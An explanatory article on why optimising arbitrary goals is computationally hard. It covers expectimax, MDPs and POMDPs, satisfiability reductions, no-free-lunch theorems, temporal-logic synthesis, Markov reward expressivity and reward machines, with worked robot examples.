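# Why optimising an arbitrary goal is computationally intractable, and which classes of agents and environments are tractable

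## What is an agent asked to compute when it pursues a goal?

Decision theory treats the pursuit of a goal as an optimisation problem. An agent, such as a person, robot or program, acts in a world that responds to its actions, and the goal ranks the courses of events that can result. To pursue the goal perfectly, the agent has to find the way of acting that scores best on average. Computational complexity theory, which studies how much time and memory problems require, provides a way to measure how hard this is. The problem ranges from easy, in small worlds that the agent sees in full, to impossible for any program. This matters for theories of agency because many of them define a rational agent as one that picks the best action, and a definition that no machine can satisfy has to be defended or replaced. Some researchers therefore look for restricted kinds of world or agent for which near-best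 action is provably feasible.

### Acting, observing and scoring

The standard model divides time into steps. At each step, the agent takes one action from a finite list and then receives one observation from another finite list. *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation* (Veness et al., 2010) describes the environment as a rule that gives the probability of each next observation, given all the actions and observations so far. That probability can depend on events any number of steps back, so a sensor reading today may depend on a button the agent pressed a year ago.

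A trajectory, or history, is the alternating sequence of actions and observations produced as an agent interacts with its environment. A policy is a rule that gives an action for every possible history so far, so it has to cover contingencies that may never arise, which a fixed list of moves does not. An objective assigns a score to each complete trajectory.

Most of the literature assumes that the score is a sum of rewards earned step by step. *Decision-Theoretic Planning* (Boutilier, Dean and Hanks, 1999) uses the example of an office robot that fetches coffee and mail. After each action, the robot might earn 3 points if no coffee request is outstanding and 1 point if no mail is waiting. Some ordinary goals, such as tidying the lab as soon as possible after 9:00 or never letting mail sit for more than ten minutes, can be expressed as a sum of rewards only if the description of the world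 also records the clock time and the age of the mail. This adds more states to keep track of.

A policy and an environment together fix the probability of every trajectory. The expected value of a policy is the average score, weighted by those probabilities, and an optimal policy has the highest expected value. For an agent that acts for $m$ steps, with $U$ as the objective, the best achievable value is

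$$V^* = \max_{a_1} \sum_{o_1} P(o_1 \mid a_1)\; \max_{a_2} \sum_{o_2} P(o_2 \mid a_1 o_1 a_2) \;\cdots\; \max_{a_m} \sum_{o_m} P(o_m \mid a_1 o_1 \ldots a_m)\; U(a_1 o_1 \ldots a_m o_m).$$

This is the expectimax formula. It maximises over actions, which the agent controls, and averages over observations, which the agent does not control. The choice of $a_2$ is inside the sum over $o_1$ because the agent makes it after seeing $o_1$.

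The office robot example shows why an agent has to look ahead, since its best first action can depend on how many actions remain. Suppose mail is waiting, someone has asked for coffee, and the robot holds neither. Fetching either item takes one action, and so does delivering it. Mail delivery always works, while coffee delivery works 30% of the time. With two actions left, the mail is worth 1 point and the coffee 0.3 × 3 = 0.9, so the robot should go for the mail. With three actions left, the mail is worth 2 points, because the robot earns the point twice. The coffee is now worth 0.3 × 6 + 0.7 × 0.9 = 2.43, because an early success earns the points twice and a failure leaves time for a second attempt, so the robot should go for the coffee.

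### How many possibilities there are

An agent with only two actions and two possible observations faces four possible outcomes at each step. Ten steps give $4^{10}$ = 1,048,576 trajectories, and fifty steps give about $1.3 \times 10^{30}$. Computing expectimax term by term requires visiting every trajectory. At a billion trajectories per second, the fifty-step problem would take about 40 trillion years.

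Policies are even more numerous. Oliehoek, Spaan and Vlassis (2011), in *Optimal and Approximate Q-value Functions for Decentralized POMDPs*, count them by multiplying the number of choices the agent has at every history. In the ten-step problem the agent has two choices at each of 349,525 histories, which makes $2^{349{,}525}$ deterministic policies. Most of these differ only at histories that the agent's own earlier choices rule out. A deterministic agent can work out what it did from what it saw, so its policy needs only one action for each sequence of observations. *Mixed Integer Linear Programming For Exact Finite-Horizon Planning In Decentralized Pomdps* (2007) draws such a policy as a tree, with an action at every node and a branch for every observation. A three-step tree has 7 nodes, which allow $2^7$ = 128 policies. A ten-step tree has 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 512 = 1,023 nodes, which allow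 $2^{1023}$ policies, a number with 308 digits.

These large counts don't prove that the problem is hard, because they rule out only the method of trying every possibility. A proof of hardness has to cover every possible method, including undiscovered ones. Expectimax, for example, finds the best of the $2^{1023}$ policies by examining about a million trajectories. It can settle each choice separately because the best action after one sequence of observations does not depend on what the agent would have done after a different one. Some objectives make the best policy obvious. If a trajectory scores one point for every step at which the agent presses the left-hand button, the best policy is to keep pressing it, at any horizon and in any world.

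### Worlds with states

Many of the known shortcuts rely on the world's next state depending only on its current state and the agent's current action. A Markov decision process (MDP) has this property, and the agent in it always sees which state it is in. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, specify an MDP by a set of states, a set of actions, a table of transition probabilities and a table of rewards.

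A simplified office robot fits the definition. It moves clockwise or counterclockwise around five locations and always knows whether mail is waiting, so there are ten states. If no mail is waiting, some arrives with probability 0.2 at each step. The robot's policy can ignore history and use only the current state and the number of steps left. Over ten steps, that still leaves $2^{100}$ policies, or about $1.3 \times 10^{30}$, the same number as before. Yet backward induction, which chooses actions for the last step first and then works back to the present, needs only about 2,000 multiplications to find the best policy, based on Boutilier and colleagues' operation count.

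A partially observable MDP (POMDP) works like an MDP, except that the agent receives only a signal that depends on the state. Suppose the robot has to check for mail with an unreliable sensor. In the mailroom, the sensor detects waiting mail 92% of the time and reports mail 5% of the time when there is none. Anywhere else it always reports "no mail", so its reports there give no information. Reacting only to the latest signal is therefore a poor policy, and the robot needs to remember earlier ones.

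The agent should remember a belief, which is a probability for each state given the history. Kaelbling and colleagues illustrate this with a corridor of four squares, where the third is the goal and the other three look identical. A robot starts on one of those three with equal probability. It tries to move east, which works nine times in ten and otherwise takes it west, and it doesn't see the goal. Its belief is now 10% for the first square, 45% for the second and 45% for the fourth. After another move east without seeing the goal, the probabilities are about 10%, 16% and 74%. The belief captures everything in the history that is relevant to the future. But beliefs form a continuum, so a problem with a handful of states becomes one with infinitely many. *Planning in Observable POMDPs in Quasipolynomial Time* (2022) points out that an optimal policy written out history by history can take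 exponential space to describe.

Even when rewards in a POMDP depend on the hidden state, an objective that scores only actions and observations can preserve the expected value of every deterministic policy. Oliehoek and colleagues construct this objective by replacing each reward with its average given the history.

### What it means for a problem to be hard

Complexity theory measures the computation a problem requires against the size of the problem's written description. A problem is tractable if some program solves it in polynomial time, which grows no faster than a fixed power of that size. Exponential time grows much faster. For a size of 100, the square is 10,000, while $2^{100}$ is about $1.3 \times 10^{30}$.

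Whether planning counts as "easy" depends on whether the environment is described state by state or by a list of features. *On the Complexity Gap Between POMDPs and Multi-Environment POMDPs* (Bovy, Probine and colleagues, 2026) follows the usual convention of writing out full tables, with an entry for every state. A list of features can be far shorter, since thirty yes-or-no features describe about a billion states. A method that is polynomial in the number of states may therefore be exponential in the number of features.

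Complexity classes are sets of yes-or-no questions, so theorists restate planning as one. *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (2013) gives the standard form: for a given process, horizon and number $K$, is there a policy with total reward at least $K$? Repeating the question with different values of $K$ narrows down the maximum reward.

- P contains the questions that a program can answer in polynomial time.
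- NP contains the questions for which every "yes" has a proof that a program can check in polynomial time. The usual example is 3SAT. Given a logical formula built from clauses such as "x or not-y or z", is there a way to set the variables true or false so that every clause holds? Checking a proposed setting is quick, though finding one may not be.
- PSPACE contains the questions that a program can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it runs. The standard example, QSAT, resembles a game in which one player sets some of the variables to make the formula true and an opponent sets the others to make it false. Expectimax has the same alternating shape, with chance in the opponent's place.
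- EXPTIME contains the questions that a program can answer in exponential time.
- Undecidable questions lie beyond all of these, because no program answers every instance correctly, whatever its time and memory. Boutilier and colleagues give the example of a search for a plan that reaches a goal with sufficient probability when the agent can observe nothing. A program can try longer and longer plans and will find one if it exists. If none exists, the search may simply never end.

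Each of the four classes contains the ones listed before it. A problem is "hard" for a class if it is at least as difficult as every problem in the class, and "complete" if it also belongs to the class. EXPTIME-complete problems provably have no polynomial-time solution. NP-complete and PSPACE-complete problems also have none if NP and PSPACE are larger than P, which is unproven but accepted by nearly all researchers.

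Hardness proofs work by reduction, a quick, mechanical translation of every instance of one problem into an instance of another with the same answer. To show that a new problem is hard, one translates a known hard problem into it, not the reverse. If 3SAT translates into a planning problem, then a fast planner would also solve 3SAT quickly, and through it every problem in NP.

Bovy and colleagues build on a reduction of this kind for a blind agent, which always receives the same observation. Each 3SAT formula becomes a world with no positive rewards, in which the best expected reward is zero if and only if some setting of the variables satisfies the formula. One way to construct such a world is to choose a clause at random at the start and hide it from the agent. The agent then sets the variables one by one and receives a penalty of 1 at the end if the chosen clause is not satisfied. Since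 the agent doesn't know which clause was chosen, it can be sure of avoiding the penalty only by satisfying every clause.

These results concern the worst case, which Boutilier and colleagues describe as how any algorithm performs on an "arbitrarily unfortunate" instance. A single family of hard instances is enough to make a problem NP-hard, so the theorem doesn't establish how often such instances occur in practice.

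The agent might also settle for an ε-optimal policy, one whose expected score lies within ε of the best achievable. Leike and Hutter (2015) observe in *On the Computability of AIXI* that when two actions are exactly equally good, choosing between them is trivial, but establishing that they are equal can be difficult. An agent that accepts an ε-optimal policy need not establish it. For MDPs that run forever, with a reward $t$ steps away discounted by a factor $\gamma^t$, Kaelbling and colleagues give a practical stopping rule. Once successive estimates of the value differ by less than δ in every state, acting on the latest estimate loses at most $2\delta\gamma/(1-\gamma)$ compared with the optimal policy. With γ = 0.9 and δ = 0.01, that is 0.18.

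Allowing an error of ε does not always make planning easier. In the blind agent's world, suppose the formula has $m$ clauses and chance picks each with equal probability. If no setting satisfies all of them, the expected penalty is at least $1/m$. A planner accurate to better than $1/m$ could therefore be used to decide whether all the clauses can be satisfied, so it is just as hard to build as an exact planner. A less accurate planner might be easy to build, so a hardness result for approximation means little until one knows how large an ε it covers.

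### Where the difficulty can come from

The goal alone can make the problem intractable, even when each action has a single known effect and the agent sees everything. If the objective may give any score to any trajectory, then with fifty two-way choices the best sequence could be any of the $2^{50}$ possible ones, and the scores of the others don't help the agent find it.

A known but complicated world is a separate obstacle, even when the goal is a plain sum of rewards. The agent has the correct tables and only has to calculate, which this literature calls "planning". The calculation becomes hard when the agent sees too little of the state, or when a short list of features describes a vast number of states.

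An agent without the tables has to learn them. A robot that doesn't know how often coffee delivery succeeds can find out only by trying, and every attempt uses up a step in which it could have delivered the mail. Some experiments do more harm than losing a step, because the agent can't undo their effects.

Finally, the difficulty depends on how many environments the agent treats as possible. A learner with three candidates has a modest task. At the far extreme, AIXI, Marcus Hutter's ideal agent, applies expectimax to a weighted mixture that includes every computable environment, a calculation no program can carry out. Leike and Hutter note that this class of environments is broader even than the POMDPs.

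## Why is an arbitrary goal hard to optimise even in a simple world?

In one simple world, an agent writes forty bits, one per step, and nothing else happens. The world has no chance events or hidden state, and the agent knows exactly how it works, so any difficulty in planning must come from the goal.

### Searching with nothing but scores

Suppose that exactly one of the $2^{40}$ possible sequences (about 1.1 trillion) scores 1 and all the others score 0, as with a combination lock. The planner can query the score of any sequence but can't inspect the scoring rule. Until it finds the winning sequence, every query returns 0, which rules out only the sequence just tried. If every sequence is equally likely to be the winner, a search that never repeats a sequence takes $(2^{40}+1)/2$ queries on average, or about $5.5 \times 10^{11}$. A planner that gives up after a billion queries succeeds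 0.09% of the time. Accepting an ε-optimal policy barely helps, because every other sequence scores 1 less than the best.

This argument covers every search method, because it depends only on the information the planner receives. The conclusion changes if the scores carry more information. If each correct bit adds a fortieth of a point to the score, 41 queries are enough. The planner scores the sequence of all zeros, then switches one bit at a time to 1 and notes whether the score rises or falls.

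Planning can also become easy if the planner can read the rule, since the rule might simply spell out the winning sequence. The difficulty then depends on how the objective is written down. A complete table of scores makes planning "tractable" in a technical sense, because the planner only has to read the table once, but the table has $2^{40}$ entries and fills 137 gigabytes even at one bit per entry. Most ways of assigning 0 or 1 to the sequences have no description much shorter than that, because there are far fewer short descriptions than assignments. Any goal that a person could state is among the few that have a short description.

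### Goals written as formulas

Planning can be hard even when the description is short. Suppose the objective is a logical formula about the bits, with a score of 1 if the bits make it true and 0 otherwise. Finding a trajectory that scores 1 is then the satisfiability problem, which was the first problem proved NP-complete, by Stephen Cook, according to the encyclopedia article *Boolean satisfiability problem*. Unlike the blind agent described earlier, whose difficulty came from a randomly chosen clause it couldn't see, this agent sees everything, and the formula is the goal itself.

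A formula with three variables is small enough to solve by hand. The agent writes the bits x, y and z, where 1 means true, and has to satisfy four clauses. Each clause fails for exactly one of the eight possible sequences.

| Clause | The only sequence that violates it |
|---|---|
| x or y or z | 000 |
| x or not-y or not-z | 011 |
| not-x or not-y or z | 110 |
| not-x or not-y or not-z | 111 |

That leaves 001, 010, 100 and 101, and the agent can write any of them. With forty variables, a clause of this kind rules out an eighth of all sequences, or about 137 billion. The sets that different clauses rule out overlap in complicated ways, and the planner has to work out whether the clauses together rule out every sequence. Unless P equals NP, no program can do this in polynomial time for every formula.

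Many formulas are still easy. Among randomly generated formulas with three variables per clause, those with few clauses relative to the number of variables are nearly always satisfiable, and most algorithms quickly find a solution. Those with very many clauses are nearly always unsatisfiable, which is often fairly easy to show. The hardest have around 4.2 clauses per variable, and about half of these are satisfiable.

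### When a coin writes some of the bits

Now let a coin flip determine y. The agent writes x, sees the coin land, and then writes z. Before, the agent could start with either bit, since two of the four satisfying sequences begin with 0 and two begin with 1. Now it should start with 0, because it can then win with probability 1 by making z the opposite of the coin. If it starts with 1, it wins only when the coin gives 0, whatever it writes for z, so it wins with probability 1/2.

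Longer versions alternate between the agent's bits and coin flips. In *Games against nature* (1983), Papadimitriou studied problems of this kind as games against a "disinterested opponent" who moves at random, and showed that several are PSPACE-complete, including deciding whether the agent can satisfy a given formula with at least a given probability.

A program can solve the problem with polynomial memory by evaluating the expectimax formula one branch at a time, keeping only a running value for each level of the tree. With forty bits, it visits up to a trillion endings but stores only about forty values.

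The hardness is easiest to see when the agent has to win with certainty. It then needs a reply to every possible run of coin flips, so the problem is equivalent to playing against an opponent who tries to make the formula false. This is the PSPACE-complete game QSAT. The need to cover every run is also why a "yes" answer no longer seems to have a short proof. A satisfying sequence of forty bits is easy to write down and check, but a winning policy against twenty coin flips has to cover about a million runs.

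This argument doesn't rule out approximation, because an agent that can't win with certainty might still win almost every time. Later work showed that closely approximating the best winning probability is as hard as computing it exactly.

### What the no-free-lunch theorem proves

A well-known theorem seems to make a more sweeping claim, that no search method is better than any other. Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, consider a finite set of candidates and a finite set of possible scores. A search algorithm looks at the candidates and scores it has seen so far and picks a new candidate to query. For any two algorithms $a_1$ and $a_2$,

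$$\sum_f P(d \mid f, m, a_1) = \sum_f P(d \mid f, m, a_2).$$

The sum runs over every possible objective $f$, and $d$ is the list of scores the algorithm has seen after $m$ different queries. So every algorithm has the same probability, averaged over all objectives, of seeing any given list of scores.

With three candidates and scores of 0 or 1, there are eight objectives. An algorithm that queries two candidates gets the scores 0 and then 1 for exactly two of the eight objectives, however it chooses the second candidate, and the same holds for the other three pairs of scores. The scores already obtained give no information about the rest. So an algorithm that always moves to the best neighbouring candidate is no better on average at finding a high score than one that always moves to the worst.

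The theorem shows that all algorithms perform equally well on average, but not that they all perform badly. Suppose scores are whole numbers from 1 to 100 and every objective is equally likely. An algorithm that queries a thousand different candidates then finds one with the top score with probability $1 - 0.99^{1000}$, or 99.996%. The combination lock is hard because only one sequence scores anything, whereas a typical random objective has many good candidates.

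The uniform average also gives nearly all its weight to objectives that nobody could write down. Wolpert and Macready accept that the problems people face are not spread evenly over all objectives, and they say they chose the uniform average mainly for theoretical reasons. But they warn that structure in a problem doesn't justify any particular algorithm, because someone has to know the structure and build it into the algorithm. In support, they show that a similar equality holds when one averages over all the possible ways of weighting objectives. According to Finadium's *“No Free Lunch” algos*, a summary of a later paper, Wolpert thinks the theorems are important because of what they imply about non-uniform weightings.

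The theorem has little to do with satisfiability, because it counts only queries. Wolpert and Macready exclude methods such as branch and bound, which uses information about the scores of partial solutions to discard whole groups of candidates. A planner that reads the clauses of a formula has information that the theorem's algorithms lack, and its difficulty is the amount of computation it needs, which the theorem does not measure.

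### Goals in temporal logic

Many practical goals concern the order of events or have no fixed deadline. Linear temporal logic (LTL), which Amir Pnueli introduced in 1977, expresses them with operators such as "always", "eventually", "next" and "until". For example, an office robot's goal might be that whenever mail arrives, the robot eventually delivers it.

In the synthesis problem, a program has to find a policy that satisfies such a formula whatever the environment does. There may be no such policy even when some trajectories satisfy the formula. Suppose the robot must announce at each step whether mail will arrive at the next one. Its announcements are all correct in many trajectories, but an environment that can react to each announcement can always make it false.

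Pnueli and Rosner (1989) studied this problem in *On the Synthesis of a Reactive Module*. Piterman (2022), in *Reactive Synthesis*, credits them with establishing that deciding whether such a policy exists is 2EXPTIME-complete. The running time can grow as $2^{2^n}$ or faster, where $n$ is the length of the formula. For $n = 10$, that number has 309 digits. This bound does not depend on an unproven assumption such as P differing from NP. Vardi, in *The Siren Song of Temporal Synthesis*, dates the algorithm to 1989 and the completeness proof to Rosner's work a year later. He attributes the running time to the translation of the formula into an automaton, a device with finitely many internal states that reads events one at a time. The first step of the translation can increase the size exponentially, and turning the result into an automaton that recognises winning strategies can increase it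 exponentially again. In response to the criticism that synthesis is impractical, he notes that the bound describes only the worst case.

An agent that has to learn its environment faces another obstacle with these goals, even with unlimited computing power. It should find an ε-optimal policy with probability at least 1 − δ, using a number of samples that grows at most polynomially with the number of states, the number of actions, 1/ε and 1/δ. *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2021) proves that a learner can guarantee this for an LTL goal if and only if some fixed number of steps always settles whether the agent has achieved the goal. That condition holds for "the light is on for the next two steps", but not for "eventually reach the goal" or "never enter the danger zone".

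Their main example has three states and two actions. From the starting state, one action leads to the goal with a small probability $p$, and the other leads to a dead end with the same probability. Otherwise the agent stays where it is. In a second world the two actions swap roles. An agent that knows which world it is in reaches the goal with certainty by repeating the right action. But for any fixed policy, the probabilities of success in the two worlds add up to 1, so no policy does better than 50% in both. The agent has to see at least one move out of the starting state to tell the worlds apart. Yang and colleagues derive the number of samples $N$ it needs:

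$$N \geq \frac{\log(2\delta)}{\log(1-p)}.$$

For δ = 0.1, this gives at least 161 samples if $p$ is 0.01 and about 1.6 million if $p$ is one in a million. Since the agent doesn't know $p$, no number of samples is certain to be enough. The result holds even if the agent has a simulator that lets it try any action in any state. When Yang and colleagues tested existing learning algorithms, the number of samples needed for a 90% chance of a near-optimal policy rose steeply as $p$ fell from 0.1 to 0.001.

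Discounted rewards avoid the problem because they make very slow successes almost worthless. Suppose reaching the goal earns 1 point, discounted by a factor of 0.99 per step. If $p$ is one in a million, even the right action is worth only about 0.0001 points, so an agent that accepts an error of 0.01 can choose either action. Yang and colleagues also point to algorithms that regain a guarantee by assuming more about the environment, such as a known minimum for every transition probability. Other researchers give "eventually" a random deadline, but Yang and colleagues leave open whether an agent can learn such goals with a guarantee.

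### What step-by-step rewards can express

Discounted rewards are easier to learn from, but they can't express every goal. A Markov reward depends only on the current state, the action and perhaps the next state. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) considers tasks defined as a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies or a ranking of trajectories. For each kind, it shows that there are tasks no Markov reward can express.

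One of their examples is "always move in the same direction" on a grid where the state is the agent's position. Always going north is acceptable, and so is always going east, but switching between them is not. The reward for moving east from a given square can't depend on whether the agent arrived there by moving east or north.

Another example has two states and two actions, and the agent should use a different action in each state. The reason this fails is clearest if the actions don't affect which state comes next. The value of a policy is then one amount for its choice in the first state plus another for its choice in the second. Write $V_{12}$ for the value of taking action 1 in the first state and action 2 in the second, and similarly for the other policies. Then

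$$V_{12} + V_{21} = V_{11} + V_{22}.$$

If the two acceptable policies both have the highest possible value, the two unacceptable ones must have it too.

Some of the counterexamples reveal little that is specific to rewards. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* includes a pair of policies that differ only in a state the agent never reaches, a case that *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) also discusses. Both policies produce the same trajectories, so any objective that scores trajectories must score them equally.

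The failures also occur in randomly generated cases. Abel and colleagues drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each setting they tested, mostly in worlds with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, Markov rewards could express only some of the sets. The share they could express fell as the acceptable policies became less alike.

A program can check in polynomial time whether a suitable reward exists and construct it if so. It compares each acceptable policy with the policies that differ from it in a single action, then looks for rewards that make every acceptable policy equally good and all the others worse. These conditions are linear in the rewards, so they are easy to solve. The check becomes NP-hard if rewards can take only finitely many values. The running time is polynomial in the length of a description that includes the task itself, and a list of acceptable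 policies can be very long.

Using several rewards at once makes more tasks expressible. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) proves that, for any set of deterministic policies, some combination of rewards characterises it. The paper also gives conditions for when a given set of rewards is enough, but no algorithm for checking them.

### Giving the goal a small memory

Another remedy is to keep a single reward and add the relevant part of the past to the state. For "always move in the same direction", the agent only needs to remember its first move. A memory with five settings, one for the start and one for each direction, lets the reward penalise any later move in a different direction. On a grid of 100 squares, this increases the number of states from 100 to 500.

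Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020) generalised this idea in *Reward Machines*. A reward machine is a small automaton that changes its internal state when certain events happen and determines the reward at each step. In their example, a robot has to bring coffee to an office without stepping on any decorations. The machine starts in a state that means "no coffee yet" and moves to a second state when the robot picks up coffee. If the robot then reaches the office, it earns 1 point and the task ends. If it steps on a decoration at any time, the task ends with no points.

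The robot is rewarded for entering the office only if it has already picked up coffee, so the reward depends on the past. But given the current state of the machine, it depends only on the current state of the world. Toro Icarte and colleagues show that pairs of world and machine states form an ordinary MDP in which every policy has the same value as before. With $|S|$ world states and $|U|$ machine states, the new MDP has about $|S| \times |U|$ states. Standard methods such as backward induction then work, and the computation time stays polynomial in $|S|$ and $|U|$. The agent must be able to detect the events that the machine responds to.

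Toro Icarte and colleagues note that reinforcement learning usually treats the reward as a black box, even though someone has to program it and could show the agent the code. For the combination lock, the reward can be written as a machine with 42 states, one for each number of correct bits so far, from 0 to 40, and one for failure. A planner that can read this machine finds the winning sequence immediately, while one that can only query scores needs half a trillion attempts on average.

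Reward machines can't express every objective either. They distinguish between histories only by patterns a finite automaton can recognise, so they can't keep an unlimited count of the agent's visits to a place. Counting up to 100 visits takes 101 states.

Size is the more serious limit, because a goal with many independent parts can require an enormous machine. A robot with ten errands, each either done or not done, needs a memory with $2^{10}$ = 1,024 settings, and with thirty errands it needs more than a billion. The same growth occurs in satisfiability, where tracking whether the agent has satisfied one clause takes two settings, but tracking $m$ clauses can take up to $2^m$. If a program could quickly build a small machine for every formula, it would solve satisfiability in polynomial time, and P would equal NP.

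## How hard is planning when the world is fully known?

An agent whose goal is a sum of step-by-step rewards avoids the difficulties of complicated goals. If it also knows its world completely, it only has to calculate what to do, but that can take anything from under a second to forever, depending on the world.

### Backward induction

Take a robot whose battery is full, low or flat. At each step it either works or charges. Working earns 2 points and, with probability 1/2, drains the battery by one level. Charging earns nothing and fills the battery. Once the battery is flat, the robot can neither work nor reach the charger, so it earns nothing more.

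Backward induction finds the best policy by starting at the last step and moving backward. With one step left, charging would come too late to be useful, so the robot should work unless the battery is flat. With two steps left and a low battery, working earns 2 points immediately and leaves an even chance of earning 2 more, for an average of 3. Charging earns only the 2 points from the final step, so the robot should work. With three steps left and a low battery, working is worth 2 + ½ × 3 = 3.5 points. Charging is worth 4, the value of a full battery with two steps left, so the robot should charge.

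| Steps left | Full | Low | Flat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 (work) | 2 (work) | 0 |
| 2 | 4 (work) | 3 (work) | 0 |
| 3 | 5.5 (work) | 4 (charge) | 0 |

In general, the best achievable value in state $s$ with $t$ steps left is

$$V_t(s) = \max_a \Big[ R(s,a) + \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, V_{t-1}(s') \Big],$$

where $R(s,a)$ is the reward for taking action $a$ in state $s$, and $V_0$ is zero everywhere. Each row of the table needs only the row above it. The method works because the value of a state with a given number of steps left is the same however the agent got there, so the planner can calculate it once and reuse it for every history that leads to that state.

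With $S$ states, $A$ actions and $H$ steps, the planner performs about $S^2AH$ multiplications. For a thousand states, ten actions and a hundred steps, that is a billion multiplications, which an ordinary computer can do in about a second, even though there are $10^{100{,}000}$ possible policies. Dobson, Jog and Shiu (2026), in *Quasipolynomial-Time Planning for Decodable POMDPs*, summarise this as a running time of order $K^4$ when $S$, $A$ and $H$ are all at most $K$.

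Planning stays polynomial when the agent acts forever and either discounts its rewards or maximises their long-run average, because linear programming can then find the best policy. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis (1987), in *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes*, showed that all these versions are P-complete, which means they are among the hardest problems in P. A planner therefore probably can't save much time by spreading the work over many processors, although it can when each action has only one possible outcome.

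### Worlds made of many objects

Even a running time that is polynomial in the number of states can be impractically long when the world contains many objects. The complete office robot example of Boutilier and colleagues has 5 × 5 × 2⁴ = 400 states, from five locations, five levels of lab tidiness and four yes-or-no facts about mail and coffee. Every further yes-or-no fact doubles the number. A hundred doors, each open or shut, have $2^{100}$ states. A full table of transition probabilities for them, which some of the results in *On the Complexity of Solving Markov Decision Problems* (2013) require, would have about $1.6 \times 10^{60}$ entries per action.

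Planning becomes hard when the objects in an environment constrain one another. Having many states is not enough by itself. A hundred doors have $2^{100}$ possible states, but if the agent can open any door at any time, it can open them all in a hundred actions. Now suppose the agent faces a row of a hundred lights, all off. It can switch on a light only when every light to its right is on, and doing so turns all of those off. The rules are short, but each action adds one to the binary number that the lights represent, so the agent needs $2^{100}-1$ actions to get every light on at once.

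Classical planning is the study of fully known worlds without chance events. The planner knows the starting state and the conditions and effects of each action, and must decide whether any sequence of actions reaches the goal. Tom Bylander proved in 1994 that this problem is PSPACE-complete, and that it becomes easy only under severe restrictions on the actions. Objects in the world can represent a computer's memory cells, and actions can represent the steps of its program, so a fast planner could predict the outcome of any program that uses a limited amount of memory.

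A polynomial amount of memory is enough for the planner too, even when the plan itself is too long to store. To find out whether the agent can get from one state to another in at most $2^{100}$ actions, the planner tries each possible halfway state and checks each half the same way, with a limit of $2^{99}$ actions. It can reuse the memory from the first half for the second. This takes an astronomical amount of time, but the checks nest at most a hundred deep, and each level stores only a few states of a hundred bits each.

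Adding chance events moves the problem up to EXPTIME. Deciding whether the agent can reach the goal with at least a given probability is EXPTIME-complete, so it provably has no polynomial-time solution. If the plan may last only a polynomial number of steps, the problem is PSPACE-complete.

*Nonapproximability Results for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Lusena, Goldsmith and Mundhenk, 2011) shows where this hardness comes from by turning a logic circuit into a world. The agent starts at the circuit's output and walks backwards to the inputs. At an OR gate the agent chooses which way to go, and at an AND gate a coin flip decides. The agent earns a reward if it ends at an input whose value is 1. It can be certain of the reward exactly when the circuit outputs 1, because an OR needs one true input and an AND needs both. Backward induction solves this quickly if the circuit is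 written out gate by gate. But a short description can specify a regular circuit with exponentially many gates, and the corresponding world then has a short description too.

Lusena and colleagues prove that approximation is also EXPTIME-hard here if the planner has to come within a fixed number of points of the best value. The rewards in their proof are so large that writing down the best value can take exponentially many digits, so a fixed number of points is an extremely strict standard. The theorem rules out a fast method that can reach any requested accuracy, but it leaves open whether a fast method could achieve, say, half of the best value.

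### Acting on a belief

Hidden state makes planning hard even in worlds that have few states and complete tables. The agent then has to act on its belief about the state. After it takes action $a$ and receives observation $o$, Bayes' rule turns its belief $b$ into

$$b'(s') = \frac{P(o \mid s') \sum_s P(s' \mid s,a)\, b(s)}{P(o \mid b,a)}.$$

The sum gives the probability of the next state based on the old belief, and the factor $P(o \mid s')$ gives more weight to states in which the observation was likely. The denominator makes the probabilities add up to 1.

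Suppose the robot has no battery gauge. It starts with a full battery and works for two steps. Its battery is now full with probability 1/4, low with probability 1/2 and flat with probability 1/4. If the robot notices that it is still running, it can rule out a flat battery, and the probabilities of full and low become 1/3 and 2/3. Over four steps, a robot with a gauge can earn an average of 6.75 points, while a robot without one can average at most 6.5, by working at every step.

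The new belief depends only on the old belief, the action and the observation. A POMDP is therefore equivalent to an MDP whose states are beliefs, which the agent always knows. Backward induction would solve this MDP if it had a manageable number of states, but there are infinitely many possible beliefs.

### The hidden clause

The blind agent from the 3SAT reduction shows most clearly why hidden state makes planning hard. It sets the variables of a formula without knowing which clause was picked uniformly at random. If it earns 1 point for satisfying that clause, its best expected reward is 1 exactly when the whole formula is satisfiable.

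Three variables can form eight clauses, from "x or y or z" to "not-x or not-y or not-z". Every setting of the variables violates exactly one of them, so an agent that can't see which clause was chosen at random can expect a reward of at most 7/8. An agent that knew the clause could earn the point every time by making one of its three parts true. The world is small, since about fifty states are enough to record the chosen clause, the variable the agent sets next and whether the clause is already true.

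Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis used a similar reduction to prove that planning without observations is NP-complete over a finite horizon. The problem is in NP because a policy without observations is a list of actions, and a planner can write down the list and calculate its expected reward in polynomial time.

In a single round, a rough answer is easy to get. Random settings satisfy any clause of three different variables with probability 7/8, so every such formula has a setting that earns at least 7/8. Lusena and colleagues close this loophole by making the agent play $m^2$ rounds in a row, where $m$ is the number of clauses. Chance picks a new clause in each round, and the agent earns its only point if it gets through all of them. If the formula is satisfiable, the agent can repeat the same satisfying setting and is certain to win. If not, it fails each round with probability at least $1/m$,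 so its probability of winning is at most

$$\left(1 - \frac{1}{m}\right)^{m^2} \leq e^{-m}.$$

With the eight clauses above, the agent plays 64 rounds and has a 0.02% chance of winning. The world still has only about 3,000 states. For an unsatisfiable formula with twenty clauses, the chance of winning is at most two in a billion.

A planner that always found a policy worth at least 1% of the best could therefore recognise every satisfiable formula with five or more clauses. Lusena and colleagues prove that, for any fixed percentage above zero, a polynomial-time planner with such a guarantee exists if and only if P equals NP. They measure error as a fraction of the best value. Keeping the error within a fixed number of points is no easier when rewards have no upper limit, because one could multiply all the rewards by a thousand, run the planner and divide the resulting value by a thousand,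 which would make the error a thousand times smaller.

### When the agent has to remember what it saw

Observations help the agent but make planning harder, because the policy must specify an action for every possible sequence of observations. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis proved that finding the best policy for a finite-horizon POMDP is PSPACE-complete. The theorem assumes that the model is given as complete tables and that the horizon is polynomial in the number of states. According to Dobson and colleagues, the problem stays PSPACE-hard when each state always produces the same observation and the transition probabilities never change.

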